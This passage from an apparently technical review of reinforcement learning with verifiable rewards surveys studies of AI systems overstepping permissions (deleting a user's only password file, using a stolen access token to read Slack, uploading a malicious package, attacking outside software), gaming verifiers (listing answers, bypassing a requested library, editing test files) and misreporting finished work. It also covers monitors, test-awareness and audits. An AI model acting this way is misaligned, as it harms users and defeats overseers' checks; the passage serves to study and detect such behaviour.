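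This can't be the whole explanation, because EA-GRPO never gives a failing response a higher reward than a passing one. It applies the penalty only to passing responses, in groups where at least 80% of attempts pass, and takes away at most 5% of the reward. Zhan and colleagues' other runs with the smallest model suggest that partial credit for fixing bugs also matters:

| Reward added to the verdict | Tasks passed | Edit precision | Lines changed |
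|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| $F_1$, as in PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

Rewarding precision without recall lowered the pass rate by almost three points, even though precision counts only lines that repair something. Rewarding recall alone raised the pass rate by two points and still made edits much smaller. When every attempt in a group fails, EA-GRPO gives them all zero reward, but a recall reward can still score an attempt that fixed one of two bugs higher than the others.

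Zhan and colleagues also cite RECAP, which trains a second model to shorten finished repairs, as an example of a method that lowers the pass rate. It passed 38.1% of tasks with the smallest model and 47.6% with the middle one, far below verdict-only training. But RECAP shortened repairs from the untrained models, which had passed only 36.5% and 41.2% of tasks, so the shortening didn't lower the pass rate.

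### Leaving correct code alone

PreciseCoder made models more likely to leave correct programs unchanged, although its training data contained none. The prompt in this test said that the code had bugs, however, so a model had to contradict the prompt to get the right result. Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt that asked the model to check for bugs first and return correct code as it was:

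| Model | Untrained | Verdict only | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.3% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% |

The better prompt helped every model, and it helped the untrained models most. Verdict-only training still made models of all three sizes more likely to change correct code, but those changes didn't do more damage overall. With the original prompt, models of every size broke a smaller share of correct programs after verdict-only training. The middle model's share fell from 18.7% to 11.4%.

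Another way to teach a model not to make unnecessary edits is to include correct programs in training. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged. For buggy programs, the reward depended only on whether the model's fix passed the tests. With the original prompt, the two smaller models left 73.7% and 71.8% of correct programs unchanged after this training. Their edits to buggy programs also became smaller and more precise, but their pass rates on those programs were 4.5 and 2.6 percentage points lower than with verdict-only training.

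PreciseCoder uses extra computation to avoid changing correct programs. With the original prompt, the trained 9-billion-parameter model used its full allowance of about 16,000 reasoning tokens on 99% of the correct programs, whereas the untrained model averaged about 9,200. The trained model left 52% of programs unchanged when it used the full allowance, but only 14% when it stopped earlier, usually after identifying a supposed bug. It therefore left programs unchanged mostly because it searched until the allowance ran out, rather than because it recognised early that the code was correct.

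Scoring the edits adds only 5% to 7% to the training time, but each task needs a reference repair, either from a person or from a model whose repair passes the tests.

### Duplicate payments and extra form fields

Unrequested changes can have more serious consequences when a model acts in other software, where it might make a second payment or alter a record. Abrich audited the verifiers of two agent benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow.

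The audit adapts mutation testing, a method that programmers use to find gaps in test suites by planting faults in a program. Here the correct run plays the part of the program:

1. Start with the benchmark's own solution to a task.
2. Make one change by hand, such as leaving out a step, entering a wrong value or adding something that nobody requested.
3. Carry out the altered run through the benchmark's normal actions.
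4. Inspect the resulting data separately, then let the verifier grade the run.

In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the altered run still passed. The verifier matches each new request to an expected payment by recipient, so both copies match the same payment, and no test counts the requests.

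Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 of the altered runs passed. In 33 of those, the repetition added nothing that the separate check could count. The other six were confirmed errors, in three versions of the payment task and three versions of a task that adds songs to a queue. A single assertion that each coworker who still owed money had exactly one new request fixed the payment task, and a similar assertion counted the songs. Together they rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

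The new assertions cover only the duplicates. Abrich also tried them on 13 agent runs that the original tests had accepted, and all 13 passed. One of those runs had also started playing music, which wasn't part of the task.

WorkArena has a check for unrequested changes to its forms. A script in the page sets a flag when someone changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the verifier checked only after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs in which an extra field had been changed. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result, mostly because serial numbers changed or the run couldn't edit the field.

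Checking after every step caught some of the extra changes. The verifier rejected all 12 runs that filled the extra field first. Among runs that filled it last, the verifier rejected all four in which the field was a drop-down menu but accepted all eight in which it was a text or reference field. A browser reports a change to a text or reference field only when the user leaves the field, which in these runs happened at the click on the submit button. A repaired verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs in its test and accepted the 12 correct ones.

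Both verifiers were much better at catching errors in the requested work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs where that work was missing or wrong, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. Abrich read the verifiers' code before choosing the changes, which partly explains the difference.

The payment task is in AppWorld's training data, and three published RL methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests. These methods would give the duplicate run the same full reward as the correct one. Abrich didn't train a model, so the audit doesn't show whether duplicates become more common during training.

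Agents sometimes repeat payment requests. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed, so none earned an undeserved pass. Nine of them failed a test that required exactly one new request.

### Overreach by coding agents

Two benchmarks measure how often coding agents do more than the user asked when given harmless requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Gen, which has 500 scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. The run counts as a success on the requested task because the junk is gone.

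The main question about such tests is how clearly the prompt states what the agent may do. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one includes a statement of the permitted scope. The table shows how often Claude Code overreached with three models:

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
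| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the scope therefore seems to help considerably, but these hand-picked scenarios probably exaggerate the average effect. In the main benchmark, where the wording, files and other details also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points. Results from the small set also varied with the random seed. For MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement, one seed gave 21.1% and another gave 6.6%.

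The second benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shares some authors with the first. *SNARE* tested four coding agents with five models each, and 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests involved overreach. In a database migration task, for example, agents copied a live password into a file instead of referring to it by name.

Qu and colleagues call the 19.51% figure an elicitation rate because it doesn't estimate how often overreach happens in ordinary use. SNARE directs more of its runs to the kinds of scenario that have produced the most overreach, and adds wording or files that push the agent towards it. It also counts any unsolicited file that an agent adds or deletes, even if the user would have accepted the change.

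The two benchmarks disagree sharply about one of the agents, as the results for Sonnet 4.6 show:

| Coding agent running Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands had the lowest rate in OverEager-Gen and the highest in SNARE. SNARE's broader definition of overreach and its choice of scenarios may both contribute to this difference, but neither benchmark separates their effects. A ranking of products based on only one benchmark would be unreliable.

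Both benchmarks measure finished products and include no models from before RLVR, so they do not show that RLVR caused the overreach. The software around the model, including its rules for when to ask for permission, also affects overreach a great deal. In SNARE, the choice of coding agent accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overreach, the choice of model for 21%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 23%.

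### Destructive actions in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra overreached less than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised transactions in 18.8% of cases and took destructive actions in 2.9%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 0.0%. When the models also had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, unintended outcomes fell to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model took a destructive action.

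OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, the user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

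GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This awareness doesn't explain the whole difference in serious flags, since GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it. OpenAI also penalises unauthorised actions during training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a reward based only on task success.

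OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to models assuming they may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, also described in the card, supports this. In simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

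Anthropic's June system card reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. In September, Anthropic described more serious cases from cybersecurity tests that had accidentally given models access to the real internet. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python package repository. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to cause harm in narrow pursuit of a task. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of these incidents.

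## Shortcuts that earn full marks

A model that makes a duplicate payment request or rewrites a neighbouring function has usually also done the requested work. A model that takes a shortcut such as Fix D earns full reward without doing that work, so a better verifier could in principle reject its response.

### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and state which trains head east and which head west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference. If train 0 has a red car and heads east, while train 1 has a blue car and heads west, a good rule is that trains with a red car head east. A model can instead just state that train 0 heads east and train 1 heads west. This explains nothing, but it passes a verifier that only checks the direction of each listed train.

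Helff and colleagues catch such lists by checking the same output again after renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other properties as they were. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. This check, called isomorphic perturbation testing, doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. It also catches disguised lists, such as a "rule" that a train heads east if it has one of ten named cars.

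Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. The last column adds shortcuts to genuine solutions, which gives the score that the weaker verifier would report:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250, genuinely solved | Hardest 250, accepted by the weaker verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
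| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |

With the weaker verifier, GPT-5 Nano would beat GPT-5 on the hardest puzzles.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The eight models they classify as trained without it took none. The researchers had to guess the training method for OpenAI's models, however. OLMo-3 7B and 32B also took no shortcuts, although both were trained with RLVR, so this training doesn't always produce them. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B for longer, took 13. This suggests that the amount of training matters, though 13 is a small number.

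A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the weaker verifier, rewards for the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, only the reward for the original puzzles kept rising, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

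Selection can explain why shortcuts cluster on hard puzzles. If a model almost never finds the rule, a list may be the only response that passes, so the list gets all the reinforcement. On puzzles where the model often finds the rule, most of its accepted responses are real rules.

### A demo in place of the library

Released coding agents can also pass accurate tests without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in another web framework. Their 222 tests of the table's behaviour run on a small demo application that is supposed to use the library, because the library does nothing visible by itself.

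Some runs had no access to the tests. Others could run them and see which ones failed, but couldn't read their code. In half of those runs, the instructions warned that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four parts of the table, such as sorting and column resizing, used the library. The table counts the runs in which at least one part worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo:

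| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude Opus 4.7: library bypassed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: library bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165–189 | 0 of 3 runs | 148–173 | 0 of 3 runs |
| Tests, with warning | 222 | 0 of 3 runs | 161–222 | 2 of 3 runs |
| Tests, looser instructions | 222 | 2 of 3 runs | 221–222 | 3 of 3 runs |

The run that passed only 161 tests never used the tests during development. In another run, GPT-5.5 put everything into one 1,758-line file and wrote no library, but still listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished in its closing message.

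To confirm that a library was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced its code for one part of the table with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run that did use its library, the same change made 12 of them fail.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would pass every test. But the user asked for a library and the tests can't detect where the behaviour comes from, so the result is still a shortcut. The demo itself may explain part of the contrast, since the agents without tests never built one and had nowhere else to put the behaviour. But four Claude runs built a demo that used the library throughout, so having a demo doesn't force an agent to bypass it. The experiment involved no training, but a reward based on these tests would score the runs with unused libraries as highly as the others.

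### Wrong patches in training data

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* also counts wrong patches in data already used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts at fixing bugs, all of which had passed their tests. The audit ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference fixes, excluding patches whose text matched the reference. It found that 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report.

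Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. Wrong fixes therefore make up 6.4% of the 873 if both models must agree, or 10.5% if either verdict is enough. No person checked the verdicts. One wrong patch checked for the exact case in the test, as Fix D does. Another removed security checks from a login service. The model that wrote the patches learned by imitating the recorded attempts, so the audit doesn't show how often wrong patches earn rewards during RLVR. In a newer collection of attempts that had earned a reward, 9 of 384 (2.3%) were wrong.

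A better verifier would reject these patches, and the audit eventually produced suitable tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes it found in the first collection. But such tests are easy to get wrong. In an earlier experiment on SWE-bench Verified, 62% of the new tests a language model wrote rejected the reference fix.

A verifier can also become inadequate as models improve. In a search for wrong patches that pass, Claude Sonnet 4 found them for 22% of 49 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 58%. SWE-bench Pro's makers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed for 23 of 100 tasks in the new version.

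### Inherited or amplified

RLVR can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has produced it. Researchers disagree about whether the shortcut then keeps roughly the share of accepted responses it had before training or comes to make up most of them.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about a hundred generated tests per task. Among responses that passed the original tests, the share that failed the generated ones hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of these failures were real errors, and the rest had other causes, such as faulty generated tests. On new tasks, the two copies' pass rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average over five runs.

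The untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang took 16 samples per task before training, and wrong programs passed on largely the same tasks where training later rewarded them (rank correlation 0.80). Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in these mistakes either, although the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise in one of the models.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that RLVR can strongly amplify a rare tendency to cheat. Their models solved arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, but could also edit the file that tested it. With RLVR alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but during RLVR two of them came to cheat more than 96% of the time.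 Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned in the same way, stayed near zero.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. One of the heavy cheaters almost always tampered with the test file, while a model that had learned to cheat through RLVR alone changed the puzzle's target number. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports little cheating in the same environment when training also used human examples, even though a tenth of those examples contained cheating.

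Finding that a model never exploits its grader before training is weak evidence that it won't do so during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that never exploited its grader in earlier tests did so in 49.8% of responses after it discovered a flaw in the grader during training.

### How many tasks a shortcut works on

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for why these studies disagree. The exact optimum of RLVR with a KL penalty shows that training should not change the mixture of right and wrong answers among those accepted. Real training does change it, partly because updates on one task also affect answers to others.

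Suppose that a model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every problem and that its pass rate is $V$ on all of them. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its advantage is $1-V$ (without dividing by the standard deviation). Where the verifier rejects it, its advantage is $-V$. If a fraction $u$ of problems accept it, the average push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The push toward a wrong answer is the share of problems that accept it minus the pass rate. If three quarters of the problems accept the answer and the pass rate is 50%, the push is +0.25, so the answer becomes more common. At a pass rate of 90%, the push is −0.15, so the answer becomes less common. If only a quarter of the problems accept it, the push is −0.25 at a pass rate of 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the same kind of pull between tasks in their correction for correct programs.

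Real models don't make each mistake equally often everywhere, so Li and colleagues replace $u$ with a weighted share:

$$u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{x' \in U} K_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}{\sum_{x'} K_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}$$

Here $U$ is the set of problems on which the verifier accepts the wrong answer $h$, and $K_{xx'}$ measures how strongly an update to $h$ on problem $x'$ carries over to problem $x$. A mistake can therefore spread even if the verifier accepts it on only a few problems, if the model makes it mainly on those problems.

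Li and colleagues tested how training changes when a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. They used a model with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer for each of 64 problems, but the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. GRPO training lowered this share by 10 percentage points when every problem had a different wrong answer and raised it by 66 points when all problems had the same one. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

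The learning rate also matters. With the Adam optimiser and a low learning rate, when all problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share of wrong answers rose by only 3 points, within the margin of error. At the next higher rate it rose by 60 points, and at the two highest rates even a wrong answer that only one problem accepted became more common.

Which verifier errors get fixed can therefore matter a great deal. Li and colleagues compared removing one widely accepted wrong answer with removing the same number of errors scattered across problems. True accuracy was higher when they removed the shared answer, by 8 points at the cautious learning rate and 38 points at the next. The verifier's reward was at least 97% either way, so the training curve would not have shown the difference.

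This explanation fits the two camps. The wrong programs in Zhang's study each pass on one task, while tampering with the test file in Khalifa and colleagues' environment works on every puzzle. Listing the trains also works on every puzzle. But nobody has measured $u_{\text{eff}}$ in any of these experiments, and Li and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis. Their theory also covers just one of several effects of about the same size.

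### Other conditions for growth

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a shortcut's effect also depends on what it replaces. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept calculating properly, so accuracy still rose but levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the models wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

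Across many trigger phrases, collapse typically occurred when the phrase was already common before training and usually appeared with wrong answers. Rare phrases tended to die out if they appeared with wrong answers but could spread if they appeared with right ones. The covariance rule predicts this pattern when the reward mixes real success with the flaw. The verifier's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted fewer wrong answers led to lower accuracy because it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer.

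How often a model takes shortcuts before training doesn't reliably predict how soon they become common during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. Models that took more shortcuts at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their attempts used one. Moving from easy tasks to hard ones made models reach that point sooner. So did sampling more responses per task, which gives a rare shortcut more chances to appear and earn a reward.

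Coding RLVR can reduce shortcuts when the training tasks contain no deliberate loopholes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), ordinary training on software bugs lowered two models' cheating rates on one benchmark of impossible tasks. On another, the models ended at 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training on tasks that the researchers had made easy to cheat on. On a third, however, ordinary training raised one model's rate from 23% to 30%.

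Verifiable-reward training is more likely to leave a shortcut as common as it was before, or make it rarer, when the shortcut works on few tasks and the model can usually solve those tasks properly. The shortcut is more likely to become common when it works on almost every task, when earlier training has taught it, or when proper attempts rarely pass.

### Detecting early commitment to an answer

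A model that takes its answer from a shortcut may be confident in that answer before it does the reasoning it writes down. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this early confidence to detect shortcuts without an answer key. The method stops the reasoning after each step, forces the model to answer, and measures the entropy of its next-token probabilities. It treats low entropy as high confidence, averages the confidence over the whole reasoning, and flags a response if the average is high.

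The tests covered mathematics and predicting what code does. In some, the prompt named the answer and attributed it to a professor. In others, training prompts contained the answer without comment, for example as the question number. A third kind of test used a flawed verifier that also accepted, for example, any multiple of 5. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the flaw. The table gives the $F_1$ score for detecting shortcuts by Qwen2.5-3B. Repeated sampling is an earlier method that draws eight answers at each stopping point, and the last column is GPT-4o reading the reasoning:

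| Task and source of the shortcut | Early commitment | Repeated sampling | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, answer in prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics, flawed verifier | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, answer in prompt | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Code, flawed verifier | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

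Early commitment performed about as well as repeated sampling or better, and was more than ten times as fast. It was weaker on code, probably because code answers are longer and the first token reveals less about the rest. Asking the models how confident they were did not work. They usually reported less confidence in their shortcuts than in their genuine answers.

A reader may still be able to spot shortcuts, despite GPT-4o's poor results. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro told small models' wrong programs from correct ones with an AUROC of about 0.9, but only 0.62 on its own programs, which came from a different sample.

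A model can also commit to an answer early because it knows the answer. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues tested only difficult problems, so their results provide little evidence about false alarms on easy ones. They set the detection threshold using known shortcuts, but a trainer looking for a new kind of shortcut wouldn't have examples of it. The models they tested had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

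The method may also miss shortcuts that a model finds late in its reasoning. GPT-5 Mini listed trains more often at higher reasoning effort. A model that first tries to find the rule and lists trains if that fails would commit to its answer only near the end.

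## Measuring drift that the reward cannot show

Using early commitment to detect shortcuts works only if someone first sets the threshold with known examples. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee the right result without some outside information. Even a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, verdict, parameter value and gradient, can be consistent with both a model that solves its tasks and one that passes by shortcuts.

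### Two worlds with the same record

The proof compares two imaginary worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, while in the other, some are wrong. Training starts from the same model in both, with the same random choices, so the model produces the same first response, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the optimiser makes the same update. This repeats at every later step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record therefore raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them.

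Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't tell us which ones. If a model gives both correct and wrong accepted responses, swapping the two labels leaves the record unchanged, so any prediction about whether a particular response is correct is false in one of the two cases. An update that makes errors rarer in one case makes correct responses rarer in the other. So no training rule based only on the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses.

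The result concerns only guarantees, so a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. Anyone who knows what a median is can see that Fix D is wrong by reading it. Some unscored attributes don't need outside labels. For example, a trainer can count changed lines in the saved responses. The proof matters most for attributes that can't be determined from the text alone, such as whether a program works on untested inputs.

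### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues also derive when errors make up a growing share of accepted responses. Let $w$ be that share, and let $\bar s_W$, $\bar s_C$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of wrong accepted, correct accepted and rejected responses. Under exact gradient ascent, with a verifier that never rejects a correct response, the share grows if

$$(\bar s_W - \bar s_C)\cdot(\bar s_C - \bar s_-) + w\,\|\bar s_W - \bar s_C\|^2 > 0$$

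The second term is a form of amplification. It is never negative, and it increases with $w$ if the gradients stay the same. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses, and negative if that change favours correct responses over errors.

In one simulated task, the first term started at −1 and the second at $4w$, where $w$ is the initial error share. With an initial error share of 10%, the sum was −0.6, and correctness rose along with acceptance. With a share of 30%, the sum was +0.2, and correctness rose at first but then fell while acceptance kept rising. A growing error share doesn't always lower correctness. If acceptance rises from 80% to 90% while the error share rises from 30% to 35%, correct responses still increase from 56% to 58.5% of all responses.

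### Auditing a sample

An audit establishes whether an accepted response is correct, for example through a person's review or a more thorough test. A trainer can audit a random sample, as long as every accepted response has a known chance of selection. The trainer then weights each audited response in inverse proportion to that chance.

Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 responses, of which 200 look suspicious. The trainer audits 100 of the suspicious ones and finds 20 errors, then audits 40 of the other 800 and finds 2. The raw error rate is 22 out of 140, or 16%. But each audited suspicious response represents 2 responses, and each of the other audited responses represents 20, so the estimated total is 20 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 80 errors, or 8%.

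Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to correct training. Their language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace six digits with six pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint some of the time. The correction uses the audits to estimate which change in the parameters would make errors more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The results after training are averages of five runs:

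| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction that didn't protect the acceptance rate reached similar accuracy more slowly. The task suits auditing unusually well, because the labels are exact and errors are common from the start. If a shortcut appeared in one response in a thousand, 72 audits would probably miss it.

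### Comparing checkpoints

Drift in other attributes also needs a measurement separate from the reward. A basic procedure has five steps:

1. Save the model before RLVR and at fixed points during training.
2. Choose prompts that training doesn't use, and keep the prompts and sampling settings the same for every checkpoint.
3. Sample many responses to each prompt from each checkpoint and keep the accepted ones. Store the rejected ones separately, since calibration error needs them too.
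4. Score the attribute with an instrument that played no part in training.
5. Compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt, and average the differences with fixed weights.

Choosing checkpoints in advance avoids picking one that scored well by chance. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised average scores by 1.7 to 2 points over the checkpoint at a fixed training budget.

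Settings can change by accident. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek. When they measured a baseline again, the share of answers missing the requested final line was 1.1% instead of 24%, because a default setting had turned off the model's written reasoning. They found the mistake only because they were repeating a measurement whose result they already knew.

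A separate measure matters because training can raise a score without improving the quality that the score is meant to reflect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared revising generated code using an analyser's feedback with choosing the best of several samples. Revision did better only on the issues that the analyser itself counted, and a model judge rated the revised code lower for all four models tested.

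### The composition trap

Comparing all accepted responses at once can show drift where there is none. Suppose that a model attempts 100 easy and 100 hard problems before and after training. Its accepted answers include a caveat 20% of the time on easy problems and 60% of the time on hard ones:

| | Easy, accepted | Easy, with caveat | Hard, accepted | Hard, with caveat | All accepted, with caveat |
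|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| After | 95 | 19 | 65 | 39 | 58 of 160 (36%) |

The model adds caveats as often as before on both easy and hard problems. Caveats seem to have become much more common because it now solves more of the hard problems, where it usually adds one.

The trap can also hide real drift. If the model had halved its rate of caveats on hard problems to 30%, about 38.5 of the 160 accepted answers would have included a caveat, and the overall share would still have been 24%.

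The solution is to keep the weights fixed. With equal weight on easy and hard problems, the share of caveats is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40% both before and after. With the original 90:10 mixture, it is 24% both times. For individual prompts, the change is

$$D = \sum_x v_x\,(\bar h_x^{\text{after}} - \bar h_x^{\text{before}})$$

where $\bar h_x$ is the attribute's average among accepted responses to prompt $x$, and the weights $v_x$ add up to 1 and stay the same. Pooling all accepted responses instead weights each prompt by its current acceptance rate.

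Real attributes vary with difficulty. Wang and colleagues found more language mixing on harder tasks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos initially found that one model scored 17.5 points lower when reasoning in Greek than in English, but the English questions were easier. On matched questions, the model scored 1.4 points higher in Greek, which was within the noise. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) describes the same kind of reweighting for comparing reasoning across languages, with questions grouped by the number of languages, out of seven, in which the model answered correctly.

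Reweighting makes small samples noisier. In the example, the estimate for hard problems before training depends on only 10 accepted answers. With equal weights, the 95% margin of error on the change is about ±17 points, even if responses are independent. Collecting 100 accepted answers in each of the four groups would reduce it to about ±9 points, but at a pass rate of 10%, the hard group would need about 1,000 attempts.

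Accepted answers from two checkpoints can be compared only on prompts that both have solved. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) includes a check limited to such problems. This makes the comparison fair but excludes newly solved problems, where behaviour may differ most. The trainer should also choose the prompts with one set of samples and measure the attribute with another. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports on eight problems chosen because a model had solved each at least once in 16 attempts. The model's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those attempts but 3.6% when measured with 256 attempts per problem.

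### Matched runs and control rewards

A difference between two checkpoints shows that the model changed, but not that the verifier's reward caused the change. To show the cause, a trainer needs to compare several runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts and number of steps. Some of these runs use the verifier's reward, and the others use a control reward.

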